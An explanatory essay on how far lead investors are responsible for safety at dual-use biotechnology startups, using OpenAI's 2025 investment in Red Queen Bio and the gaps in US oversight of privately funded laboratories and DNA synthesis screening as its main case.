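# Lead investors' responsibility for the safety practices of the dual-use startups they fund

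## Startup funding, dual-use biology and the oversight of private laboratories

A lead investor negotiates the terms of a startup's funding round and usually puts in the largest share of the money. Its concerns are mostly commercial, such as whether the product works, who owns the patents and what the company might one day sell for. Some startups, however, work with dual-use technology, which has beneficial uses but can also cause serious harm. Engineered biology is the usual example. A company that redesigns proteins to make better vaccines may hold equipment and know-how that would help someone else make a disease worse. If such a company has an accident, or someone steals something dangerous from it, the founders are accountable, and perhaps the regulators too. People disagree about how far the lead investor is also accountable. A prominent case arose in 2025, when OpenAI, the developer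 of ChatGPT, invested in the biology startup Red Queen Bio.

### How a seed round works

A seed round is usually a startup's first sizeable sale of shares, or of rights to future shares, to outsiders. At this stage the company may consist of a few founders and some early data. The founders pitch to many investors until one offers a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding document that sets the price, the amount and the rights attached to the shares. That investor becomes the lead and examines the company before investing, a process called due diligence. It reads the contracts, telephones the founders' former colleagues and, in biology, often pays a specialist to look at the data. Smaller investors follow, mostly on the terms the lead negotiated, and many rely on the lead's checks instead of making their own.

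Suppose investors put $4 million into a startup that the parties agree is worth $16 million before the round. The startup is then worth $20 million, and the new investors together own a fifth of it. A lead investor that supplied $2.5 million of the money owns 12.5%. That stake is small, but the lead often gets a board seat at its new portfolio company and some contractual vetoes. The founders will also want its backing when they next need cash, perhaps in only a year or two.

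Lead investors differ in their incentives and expertise. The managers of a venture capital fund raise money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, typically for about ten years, and keep a share of the profits. Many of the startups in such a fund return little or nothing, so its results depend on a few that grow very large, and the managers have reason to dislike anything that slows a promising company down. A corporate investor puts in its own money and usually wants something besides a return, such as an early look at a technology or a new customer for its products. It may understand the startup's science far better than a fund does, and it may supply some of the startup's tools.

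A grant-maker, whether a foundation or a government agency, pays for a specified piece of work and takes no shares, so it has no vote in the company. But it can write conditions into the grant, demand reports and stop paying if the recipient breaks the conditions. Federal oversight of risky biology in the United States relies largely on this power.

### What can go wrong in a laboratory

A benchtop DNA synthesizer, which prints short stretches of DNA to order, is a clear example of dual-use technology. It can make a fragment for a hay-fever test, but it could also make a fragment of a pathogen.

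Biosafety measures prevent accidental exposure to biological agents and keep the agents from escaping. A student who wears gloves to handle baker's yeast and disinfects the bench afterwards is practising biosafety. Biosecurity measures guard against theft and deliberate misuse, for example by keeping the yeast strains in a locked freezer and logging everyone who opens it. A laboratory can do well on one and badly on the other, since excellent air filters do not stop someone from using a stolen key to take samples.

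Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, is any research that gives an organism new or enhanced properties. One example is bacteria that carry the human gene for insulin, and people with diabetes have injected the insulin they produce since the 1980s. The political fight is about a much narrower class of experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous to people.

### Four senses of responsibility

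A hypothetical startup of twelve people grows a mild respiratory bacterium to test a vaccine. An exhaust filter on one of its safety cabinets fails after its replacement date, and two technicians and a courier fall ill. The venture fund that led the startup's seed round paid for the laboratory. The fund could be responsible in at least four senses, any of which can apply without the others.

A fund that backed a laboratory may have helped to cause the harm done by the laboratory's bacterium, since neither would have existed without the fund's money. But the same is true of the landlord who let the building. If the founders showed the fund forged maintenance records, and the fund checked them as carefully as anyone could, its causal role gives little reason to blame or sue it.

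Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear another sanction for it. A landlord might refuse to rent a laboratory to a new startup until the fund investing in it guarantees the cost of any clean-up. If the laboratory then needs decontamination, the fund owes the landlord for it, even if the fund did nothing wrong. Without the guarantee, limited liability would normally protect the fund. Under this rule, shareholders can lose their investment but do not owe the company's debts.

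Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to others and face consequences, whether or not the law imposes it. For example, a university endowment that invested in a venture fund might summon the fund's managers, learn that none of them had ever asked about biosafety, and decline to invest in their next fund. The managers would have been held accountable without a court, although a courier injured by one of the fund's startups would receive no compensation as a result.

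Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame. Suppose a partner in the fund noticed the expired filter on a visit but kept quiet because the founders were about to give a demonstration to new investors. Suppose also that no replacement could have arrived in time and the founders would have carried on regardless. The partner's silence then changed nothing, so a claim for damages based on it would probably fail. If nobody ever learns of the visit, the partner will never have to explain that silence. Most people would still think the partner behaved badly.

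Arguments about investors' responsibility often shift between these senses of the word. A fund may owe others an explanation even if it cannot be sued, and showing that it financed a startup does not establish that it is to blame for the startup's safety failures.

### Who oversees a privately funded laboratory

No single American authority oversees safety at private laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes a mixture of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance, with no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity that carries enforceable penalties. It names one partial exception, the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous agents and toxins. The program applies regardless of who funds the work,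 so a startup must comply with it to keep the anthrax bacterium, but not to modify an organism that isn't on the program's list. Beyond that program, the CRS report finds, federal policy and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research. Export controls and ordinary workplace-safety law do apply to private companies, but neither involves reviewing whether an experiment should go ahead.

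The best-known safety rules for genetic engineering come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, its Guidelines prescribe containment procedures and require laboratories to report significant accidents within 30 days, or immediately if a spill at biosafety level 2 (moderate containment) leads to an overt exposure. These rules bind institutions that take NIH money for genetic engineering, and many companies follow them voluntarily. In the imagined accident above, a startup funded entirely by its seed round would have had no duty under the Guidelines to report anything to NIH. On August 19, 2026, NIH published a draft biosafety policy to replace the Guidelines, and it took comments until October 19.

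*Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, likewise describes oversight as fragmented. It adds that companies find this oversight burdensome even though it misses risks.

### The 2026 policy on high-risk research

The government has since tightened the rules for work it funds. In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. The order's main result, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on July 20, 2026 and replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens.

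The policy names two categories of research. The first, "dangerous gain-of-function research", covers experiments that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, weakening the effect of a vaccine, changing which hosts the agent infects, and bringing back an extinct agent. Engineering bacteria to make insulin falls far outside this definition. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets it. They may fund the second category, "potential" cases in which a listed outcome is merely possible, once an independent review body has confirmed that the work is outside the prohibited category.

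The other category is international research of concern. Federal agencies may never fund such work when it involves countries, institutions or individuals of concern. They may fund risky work in other countries with weak oversight after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to manage it.

The policy's prohibition applies to federal funding and does not make any experiment illegal. How far the rest of the policy applies to privately funded work depends on whether the laboratory also takes public money.

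A company with no federal funding faces no binding duty, but the U.S. Government "strongly encouraged" such institutions to adopt equivalent oversight and warned that failure to do so may affect their eligibility for future federal funding and contracts. That could be a serious threat to a startup that hopes to sell vaccines to the Pentagon, but it would hardly matter to one that plans to sell enzymes to food companies.

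A startup that accepts even one small federal life-sciences grant counts as a research institution, because the definition includes corporations and companies. It must then evaluate all its life-sciences research against the two categories, including research its investors pay for, and report any actual or potential dangerous gain-of-function work to its main federal funder every year. The agency treats the reports as proprietary business information where appropriate, so the public may never see them. But institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to have plans for preventing or stopping privately funded work of this kind. On the most natural reading, a grant-holding company that does dangerous gain-of-function research with private money must disclose it but may continue. This reading is open to some doubt, because institutions must also adopt policies for "addressing" such research across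 everything they do, and the text does not specify what addressing it involves. Institutions have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to set up those policies.

The penalties also depend on federal funding. An institution that breaks the oversight and reporting rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Agencies must also make compliance a material condition of payment, which makes claims possible under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. These penalties are heavy for a university but have little effect on a company that has never taken a federal grant.

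The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American entities would require further legislation, and it leaves privately funded research to an interagency working group, which is to explore the options. It also leaves most purely computational work outside the prohibition. A company may design a novel agent on a computer, even with federal money, unless an entity of concern is involved; the policy applies when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. A good part of the work at startups that combine artificial intelligence with biology is computational.

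### Screening of DNA orders

Laboratories that engineer organisms often order their DNA from specialist suppliers, so someone outside the laboratory has a chance to notice trouble. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack describes how orders are screened, from a supplier's perspective. The company compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack objects that a supplier that skips these checks may win the order. He also expects the comparison to become less reliable as AI tools produce sequences that resemble nothing in the databases.

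American rules on nucleic acid screening have been voluntary for most of their history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how voluntary guidance issued in 2010 was revised in 2023, how an executive order made the revised guidance a funding requirement, and how Executive Order 14292 cancelled that requirement in 2025 and left the matter unresolved.

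On November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline, the White House issued the replacement DNA screening policy, which Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan describe in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic sequence) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The policy takes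 effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

This policy is much stricter than the one it replaced, and researchers in the field mostly welcomed it while pointing out gaps. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relayed their comments from a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder but objected to the length threshold, which exempts short fragments. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the many benchtop machines already in use, for which the government encourages but does not require trade-ins and buy-backs, and to ways of altering DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford wondered whether NIST would get the money to do its part.

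The largest gap for startups is the one in Severance and Jordan's title. Privately funded laboratories may still buy synthetic nucleic acids from any supplier. A supplier that serves both federal grantees and private customers may well screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient, but it is not required to. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy states a hope that its implementation "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but provides no means of enforcement.

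Closing this gap would take an act of Congress. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene-synthesis companies screen their orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House has a counterpart, H.R. 10197, and California legislators have proposed a state version. Support is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes the same agreement between the parties and the industry but lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. In mid-November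 NTI was still urging the sponsors to merge the two bills so that one could pass early in the Congress that convenes in January 2027.

A startup can raise a seed round, rent a laboratory and begin modifying a microbe that is on no federal list, using DNA from a supplier that does not screen orders, without needing federal review of the experiment beforehand. If a federal agency funded the same work, it would attach conditions to the money and could withdraw it if the startup broke them. When the money comes from investors, the lead investor is the one who can attach conditions.

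## OpenAI's investment in Red Queen Bio and the questions it raised

Red Queen Bio grew out of HelixNano, a biotechnology company that Hannu Rajaniemi and Nikolai Eroshenko have been building since 2016. HelixNano develops drugs from messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins, and has reached clinical trials. It was working with OpenAI before the investment. Seetharaman, in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*, a report for Reuters, cites OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as saying that HelixNano had helped OpenAI create tests of the biological risks of AI.

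When he announced the new company, Rajaniemi wrote that HelixNano and OpenAI had wanted to see how far AI models could go in biology, and were surprised when the models produced new laboratory methods. He took this as a sign that AI might one day design both drugs and viruses better than any person can. The founders decided that the world would need new biological defences before it could safely have such drugs, so they spun out a separate company to build those defences.

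They launched Red Queen Bio on November 13, 2025 with a $15 million seed round. OpenAI led the round, and Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures joined. According to TechInformed, the company planned to map the biological threats that AI makes possible and prepare medical countermeasures in advance, using leading AI models, laboratory automation and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successful attempts). Rajaniemi called the approach "defensive co-scaling". He wanted the science and funding of biological defence to grow as fast as the AI industry, and said the company was working directly with AI developers to find a business model that would allow this.

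OpenAI had already run a research project with the founders, and it had probably seen more of their methods than most investors ever would. A venture fund that leads a seed round typically gets a few weeks of due diligence to learn how a laboratory works. Seetharaman does not report how much of the $15 million OpenAI supplied or what stake it received.

### Personal holdings and the approval of the deal

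Three people at OpenAI had a financial interest in the deal. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Nicole Seligman, a board member, had invested in HelixNano and were to receive shares in Red Queen Bio as part of the deal. Kwon had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, a startup incubator. OpenAI valued his stake at less than $2,500, but Seetharaman gives no figure for Altman's or Seligman's.

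The concern in such cases is self-dealing, because a company's investment in a startup tends to raise the value of everyone else's shares in it, including any owned by the company's chief executive. OpenAI dealt with this in the usual way. A spokesperson said that the executives with holdings took no part in approving the investment, and that OpenAI's chief compliance officer and the board members without a conflict reviewed and approved it.

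This conflict-of-interest review protects OpenAI's own investors from a bad deal, and people outside the company know about it only from OpenAI's description. The review could have been completed without examining laboratory safety, since a compliance officer doesn't need to know how a startup stores its samples to establish that nobody used OpenAI's money to enrich themselves. OpenAI's reviewers may also have asked about biosafety and biosecurity, but the spokesperson mentioned only conflicts of interest.

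### Samin's questions

Two days after the launch, Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, shared Rajaniemi's announcement on X with a warning about automated equipment for producing viruses. The post drew about half a million views. Samin wrote that there was potentially a startup, funded by OpenAI and collaborating with it, whose machines could print any RNA sequence, perhaps including viruses that infect people. He said the machines might be connected to the internet or managed by AI systems. He asked whether anyone trusted OpenAI with access to such equipment, and said he saw little hope except in government intervention.

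Much of this was conditional, and the rest relied on sources that Samin did not identify. He claimed that people close to Red Queen Bio had publicly confirmed that the equipment it was automating could produce viruses, but noted that such equipment is normal in a biology laboratory and not very expensive. His claim remains an allegation, and even if accurate, it may not matter much, since an incubator that grows cells for an antibody test could also grow cells for a virus. Most of the risk depends on what the laboratory puts into its machines and who controls them.

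Samin then put a series of direct questions to the company, several times over:

- Does it have equipment capable of producing viruses, and is it automating that equipment?
- Will it produce any viruses?
- Will it design new viruses, whether to develop countermeasures or for another purpose, and will it use AI to do so?
- Will OpenAI or its models have access to equipment or software for developing or producing viruses?

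Samin's post wrongly described the company as working on phages, viruses that infect bacteria but not human cells. The company denied working on phages specifically, and Samin acknowledged the mistake, adding that it was the only inaccuracy anyone had pointed out to him. Without that claim, his post did not specify which viruses the company handled.

Rajaniemi replied a few days later that the post was inaccurate. He said that Red Queen Bio used AI to generate countermeasures. He said it also ran cycles of AI training in "safe model systems", presumably harmless biological stand-ins for dangerous organisms, to develop a defensive AI whose skills would carry over to real threats. He wrote that the founders had asked before they started whether the company could do this without increasing the risk, and had concluded that it could, "with certain boundaries in place". He also said that they shared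 the concern about AI systems one day having direct control of automated laboratories and DNA synthesis.

Samin objected that Rajaniemi's reply answered none of his questions. He was mostly right, since Rajaniemi did not describe the boundaries, the equipment or OpenAI's access to it. But the reply did partly answer the question about production, because someone who trains an AI on safe stand-ins is presumably not growing dangerous viruses for that purpose. Samin did not mention any reply from OpenAI.

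### The argument on the forums

Samin also posted his questions on discussion forums, where several commenters thought he was being unfair. One found Rajaniemi's answers reassuring at first sight and regarded the original claims as rumour. The commenter argued that companies face endless rumours and don't owe a response to each. Another pointed out that Samin hadn't mentioned the company's purpose. This commenter was much more willing to accept dual-use work from people trying to reduce the risk of AI-made pathogens than from people doing reckless experiments, though it seemed unclear how much more risk was acceptable. Samin conceded that forum readers could easily have missed this context, which was in the announcement he had quoted on X, and he added it.

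Another commenter thought the founders were being blamed for trying to help. The commenter argued that they already had a biotechnology company and that nobody would have questioned them if they had kept quiet about what their research implied. The objection has some force, because a company that announces a safety mission attracts questions that a less open company avoids. It is weaker as a defence of silence, because a filter can fail despite good intentions, and a laboratory that works on defences against dangerous viruses may have more reason than most to explain its precautions.

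Samin's position was less absolute than his first post suggested. He wrote that he could see a case for gain-of-function research for vaccines and other protection, provided that it came with great transparency, strong physical and computer security, and firm limits on what AI models could access automatically. He objected that outsiders could not tell whether Red Queen Bio met those conditions. He also considered OpenAI a particularly bad company to trust with such access, because he thought it put convenience ahead of security.

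The remaining disagreement was about what to infer from the company's reluctance to answer. One commenter said that lying would count against the founders, but that declining to engage with a hostile stranger was ordinary public relations and hardly evidence of wrongdoing. Samin replied that they had engaged, because they responded to him publicly but avoided the main points. Both can be right, since a company may have innocent reasons for leaving the public without answers. An investor, unlike a stranger on X, can ask the same questions in private.

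### The wet-lab study of December 2025

A month after the launch, OpenAI published a joint study with Red Queen Bio, probably the work on new laboratory methods that Rajaniemi had promised in his announcement. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an attempt to use GPT-5, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models, to improve molecular cloning, a routine laboratory procedure. A scientist joins pieces of DNA into a ring and gets it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Often the ring doesn't form properly or doesn't enter a cell, so laboratories value any change that produces more bacteria carrying the right DNA. The test used a gene for a protein that glows green.

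GPT-5 worked on the joining step over five rounds, proposing eight to ten variants at a time and 44 in total. In each round, scientists tested the variants and counted the resulting bacterial colonies, and the best results went back to the model for the next round. For the other step, getting the DNA into the bacteria, the model proposed 13 variants in a single batch.

The scientists gave the model no guidance beyond clarifying questions, and OpenAI presents the ideas as GPT-5's own. People still chose the problem and the starting method, did the bench work, postponed variants that needed materials they did not have, and repeated the most promising experiments. The repeats mattered because the first screen had measured each variant only once. When the scientists retested the eight best joining reactions, many showed smaller effects than before.

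The best combination of changes yielded 79 times as many colonies with confirmed DNA sequences as the standard method did from the same amount of starting DNA. Most of this improvement came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria, which gave a 36-fold gain by itself. The more inventive proposal gave a 2.6-fold gain by combining two known proteins, which, as far as OpenAI knows, no laboratory method had done before.

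The figure measures the yield of one procedure in one experimental setup, not how much faster research becomes. OpenAI does not expect the new joining method to compete with the standard one for most purposes. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, Miles Wang of OpenAI said the result was "not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology" but was a novel improvement. Eroshenko had been unsure whether the model would do more than repeat published research, and he thought it had gone meaningfully further.

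OpenAI says the experimental system was benign, the task was narrow, and the researchers evaluated the model's behaviour to inform risk assessments and safeguards under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. It also acknowledges that a model able to improve laboratory methods may have implications for biosecurity. The precautions suit an experiment with a glowing protein, but they cover only one study. They don't show what rules Red Queen Bio follows in the rest of its work, or whether OpenAI asked it to adopt any.

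The same publication describes a laboratory robot that Red Queen Bio built with another company, Robot on Rails. A language model turns plain English instructions into actions for the robot, a camera system locates the equipment, and planning software works out the movements. The builders had it run the standard cloning method and one of GPT-5's early improvements side by side. The improvement raised the yield 2.13-fold when the robot did the work and 2.39-fold when people did, although the robot produced about a tenth as many colonies overall as people did.

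Bacteria with a glowing protein are very different from the automated virus production that Samin feared, and in the main study people carried out GPT-5's proposals at the bench. Still, the robot followed a procedure that one AI model had devised, using instructions that other AI software had translated. OpenAI does not describe GPT-5 sending its proposals directly to the robot. Connecting the two would be an obvious next step and would come close to the direct AI control that Rajaniemi had called a concern a month earlier.

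### What the company has said since

More recent accounts portray Red Queen Bio mainly as a developer of antibody drugs. In January 2026, AbTherx announced a partnership in which it supplies mice engineered to produce human-like antibodies, while Red Queen Bio chooses the targets and keeps the right to sell any resulting drugs (AbTherx, 2026). *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that by September the company had raised $36 million in total and planned its first clinical trials for 2027. The company is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses, and later wants to work on coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox. Its AI models propose antibodies, its laboratory grows cells to produce and test them, and the results go back into the models.

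Constantin also reports the company's statement that it never conducts dangerous gain-of-function research and never makes or isolates dangerous pathogens. This is the company's clearest public statement on safety and goes well beyond Rajaniemi's reply of the previous November, but it answers some of Samin's questions better than others.

The company has now ruled out producing the most worrying kind of virus. Its drug programme makes this plausible, since researchers can test how tightly an antibody binds to a single viral protein without having the virus. The promise does not cover harmless or weakened viruses. It also does not cover work by contractors, and somebody usually has to test an antibody against the live virus before it becomes a drug. It would be unfair to read a one-sentence assurance like a contract, but an investor doing due diligence would want to know who does that testing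 and under what containment.

Samin's question about using AI to design viruses seems to remain open. A company that prepares for pathogens that do not exist yet needs some idea of what they might look like, and AI models are a natural way to get one. Red Queen Bio could predict or design viral sequences on a computer without making any of them, which would be consistent with its promise about making pathogens. Whether it would also be consistent with its promise about gain-of-function research depends on what the company means by "dangerous". If it uses the federal definition of July 2026, that promise would not cover most purely computational work.

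The company does not appear to have said directly whether its equipment could produce viruses. AbTherx credits it with proprietary mRNA technology, so it probably has some way of making RNA to order, either in its own laboratory or through a supplier. That fits part of Samin's description, but it would fit any mRNA company, and having RNA is not the same as having a virus. The robot shows that Red Queen Bio has automated some ordinary genetic engineering, but it is unclear how far its automation goes beyond that.

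The December study is the best available evidence about OpenAI's access. In the study, GPT-5 influenced experiments by making suggestions that people carried out. The study doesn't establish whether OpenAI's staff or models have continuing access to Red Queen Bio's machines or software, and the company's statement about pathogens doesn't address this.

All of this relies on what Red Queen Bio says about itself, and no outside body is known to have checked its statement. If the company takes no federal life-sciences money, the 2026 policy on high-risk research does not require it to report to anyone. The statement is still useful because it gives investors, customers and journalists a definite promise to hold the company to, which they did not have when Samin first asked.

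### Safety policy, board seat and deal terms

A web search found no published biosafety policy from Red Queen Bio. The search may have missed one, or the company may have a thorough policy that it keeps internal, as laboratories commonly do with their safety manuals. Without a published policy, outsiders cannot tell what Rajaniemi's "boundaries" are or who would notice if someone crossed them.

The terms of OpenAI's investment are also unclear. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio on the spin-out and the seed round, names the lead investor and the amount. Neither Goodwin nor Seetharaman mentions a board seat for OpenAI or any safety conditions. These omissions are weak evidence either way, because startups and investors rarely publish their contracts. OpenAI may have a board seat, a right to inspect the laboratory and a veto over certain experiments, or none of these.

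Goodwin confirms that Red Queen Bio is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Rajaniemi said in the launch announcement that the company's governance would put the mission ahead of any individual partnership, but he did not explain how. This could protect the company from pressure by OpenAI to cut corners. It could also make it harder for OpenAI to impose safety rules that the founders disliked, depending on how the company's charter defines the mission.

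OpenAI's position may also have changed since 2025. The total of $36 million implies that Red Queen Bio has raised about $21 million beyond the seed round, and Constantin does not report who provided it. If another investor led a later round, OpenAI might no longer be the outside investor with the most influence over the company.

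## The view that responsibility lies with the company and the state

Some people would say that OpenAI did nothing wrong even if it never asked Red Queen Bio about biosafety. In their view, a company's managers are responsible for the safety of its laboratory, and public authorities for making and enforcing the rules. An investor may ask about safety to protect its own money, since an accident could ruin the company, but it doesn't owe the public an inspection.

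Four claims support this view: that the company knows its laboratory and the investor does not, that sharing responsibility among several people weakens the person in charge, that limited liability makes risky research fundable, and that a public regulator should handle dangers to the public. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, they might agree that investors understand little about laboratories but still insist that investors help pay for any damage.

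### Knowledge of the laboratory and authority over it

The scientists at a startup know what is in the freezer, who has the keys and what they plan to try next week, while the investor mostly knows what they tell it. Even a partner with a doctorate in biology may visit only a few times a year, and a safety cabinet that works during a visit can fail a week later.

Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) made a general version of this point in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*. They argued that investors who spread their money over many companies have neither the expertise nor the incentive to monitor the people who run each one. They saw this as part of a useful division of labour, in which investors without managerial skill finance the work of skilled managers who lack money.

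Their model was the large corporation with many small shareholders, whereas a lead investor has examined the company and often sits on its board. The claim about knowledge is convincing for the daily running of a laboratory, but less so for a decision such as whether to work with live viruses at all, which a director can understand without laboratory skills.

The argument about divided responsibility is that an investor's involvement can make safety checks less careful. Suppose a startup's biosafety officer has doubts about an experiment. If she alone can stop it, she knows that an accident will be her fault. If the investor's consultant must also approve it, she may let it pass because she expects the consultant to catch any problem, while the consultant assumes that she has already checked. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) describes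 a similar situation in government, in which at least eight federal programs share the work of biological safety and security and nobody is clearly responsible for it.

This is a good argument against having a second person approve every experiment, but it doesn't rule out all investor involvement. An investor could insist that the company give one officer the power to stop work, and then leave the decisions to that officer.

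### Limited liability and the funding of risky research

Easterbrook and Fischel asked what would happen without limited liability, if any shareholder could owe all of a company's unpaid debts. A wealthy investor would have to watch each company closely, and the other shareholders too, because creditors would pursue whoever could still pay. Spreading money over thirty companies would no longer reduce risk, since any one of them could ruin the investor. Managers would then turn down uncertain projects, such as new products, even those that were worthwhile on average.

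Some of the benefits they listed depend on shares trading freely at a single market price, and a startup's shares do not trade that way. But the arguments about diversification and uncertain projects apply well to venture capital, because a fund that expects most of its companies to fail could hardly operate if each failure might cost it all its assets.

Easterbrook and Fischel acknowledged that limited liability leaves some risk with people who never agreed to bear it, such as those a company injures. They expected that the incentive to buy insurance would keep this risk small. *Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) argues that they missed the main objection, which is that limited liability attracts extra capital only to the extent that companies avoid paying for the harm they do. LoPucki names artificial intelligence and virus laboratories among the technologies that could make the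 problem worse.

### A public regulator for private laboratories

A contagious pathogen could injure people who have never heard of the company that released it and have no say in which fund leads its seed round. A fund that demands expensive precautions may also lose the deal to one that doesn't. A regulator can impose the same precautions on every company, so that none gains by skipping them.

In a white paper from the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University, Snyder and colleagues want Congress and the president to go further than the existing rules, most of which depend on federal funding. They propose an independent agency that would report to the president and be separate from every department that funds, conducts or promotes biological research. Its rules would apply to all research in the United States, whoever paid for it.

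Laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents, or do the most worrying dual-use research, would have to register with the agency and meet its standards for design and operation. Inspectors would visit more often where the work was riskier or the laboratory's record was poor. The agency would itself review experiments on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It would also monitor sales of specialized equipment, such as the suits worn in maximum-containment laboratories, to find laboratories that should have registered.

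The agency would treat most breaches as something to learn from and penalize only recklessness, deliberate wrongdoing and repeated failures. A separate office would advise laboratories and give legal protection to those that followed its advice. A small startup could get expert help from this office that its investors might be unable to provide.

Snyder and colleagues point out in their white paper that Switzerland, Canada and the United Kingdom have more unified oversight than the United States and are at least comparably productive in research. This suggests that strict rules need not stop good science, although countries also differ in their universities and research budgets. Snyder and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether many current safety requirements work.

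The proposed agency's laboratory standards would begin with a list of dangerous agents, so most of the standards might not apply to a startup that worked only with harmless stand-ins. Snyder and colleagues hope that the agency would eventually judge the risk of the work instead of relying on a list.

### A worked example of uncovered harm

A hypothetical company has $15 million in assets, no insurance, and full legal liability for any harm it causes. Its work carries a 1% risk of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. But the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $15 million, or $150,000, and victims and taxpayers bear the rest.

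A better air-handling system would cost $1 million and halve the risk. It would save society $50 million in expected harm but save the company only $75,000. A company that cared only about money would not buy it.

Founders also care about their reputations and the health of their staff, among other things, and many would pay for the system anyway. But the financial incentive is far too weak, and it does not grow with the danger. The company's expected loss would still be $150,000 if the accident would do $100 billion of harm.

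### Pro rata liability

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman proposed to close this gap by making shareholders pay. A tort is a wrong, such as a negligent injury, for which the victim can sue. If a company's torts did more damage than the company could pay for, each shareholder would owe a part of the shortfall in proportion to their stake. Lenders and suppliers would have no such claim because, unlike someone who catches a disease from a laboratory, they can study a company's finances before they deal with it and charge more if it looks weak.

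The problem was already real when they wrote. Eleven asbestos companies had gone bankrupt since 1982. The trust for victims of one of them, Johns-Manville, had used up its $1.7 billion after settling about 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

Hansmann and Kraakman illustrated their pro rata rule with a hotel fire that does $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay for. A wealthy investor owns 5% of the company, and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. The victims could claim the whole $200 million from the investor under joint and several liability, the usual rule for partnerships, but only $10 million under the pro rata rule.

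This answers much of Easterbrook and Fischel's case. An investor whose liability depends only on the size of its own stake need not monitor other shareholders' wealth, and can still reduce its risk by holding small stakes in many companies. California had a pro rata rule from 1849 to 1931, evidently without crippling its industry. However, large tort claims were rare in that period, so California's experience is weak evidence of how the rule would affect safety.

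The rule would change the calculation for a shareholder with 13% of the hypothetical company, roughly what a lead investor might hold. After the company had paid out its $15 million, the shortfall would be $9.985 billion, and the shareholder would owe about $1.3 billion of it.

| Who bears the loss | Expected loss | Saving from halving the risk | Cost of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 million | $50 million | $1 million |
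| The company | $150,000 | $75,000 | $1 million |
| 13% shareholder, limited liability | $19,500 | $9,750 | $130,000 |
| 13% shareholder, pro rata liability | $13 million | $6.5 million | $130,000 |

The shareholder would lose money on the air-handling system under limited liability, but it would gain under the pro rata rule even if it paid the full $1 million itself.

It might also refuse to invest at all. An expected loss of $13 million is more than six times the shareholder's part of the company's assets, and even after the precaution the expected loss would be more than three times that part. Hansmann and Kraakman would accept this result. In their view, a small company that survives only because its potential victims carry the risk is subsidized by them, and there is no reason to assume that it should exist. That seems right for a hotel that saves money on sprinklers but more doubtful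 for a vaccine startup, because a good vaccine also protects many people who never pay the company. If investors bore all the harm but received only part of the benefit, they would fund too little of this research.

Hansmann and Kraakman conceded that the rule would also make large stakes in risky companies less attractive, and so reduce the number of shareholders with a strong reason to monitor the managers. They expected the loss to be small in companies with publicly traded shares. It could be serious in a startup, where the investor with the large stake is often the only outsider monitoring it.

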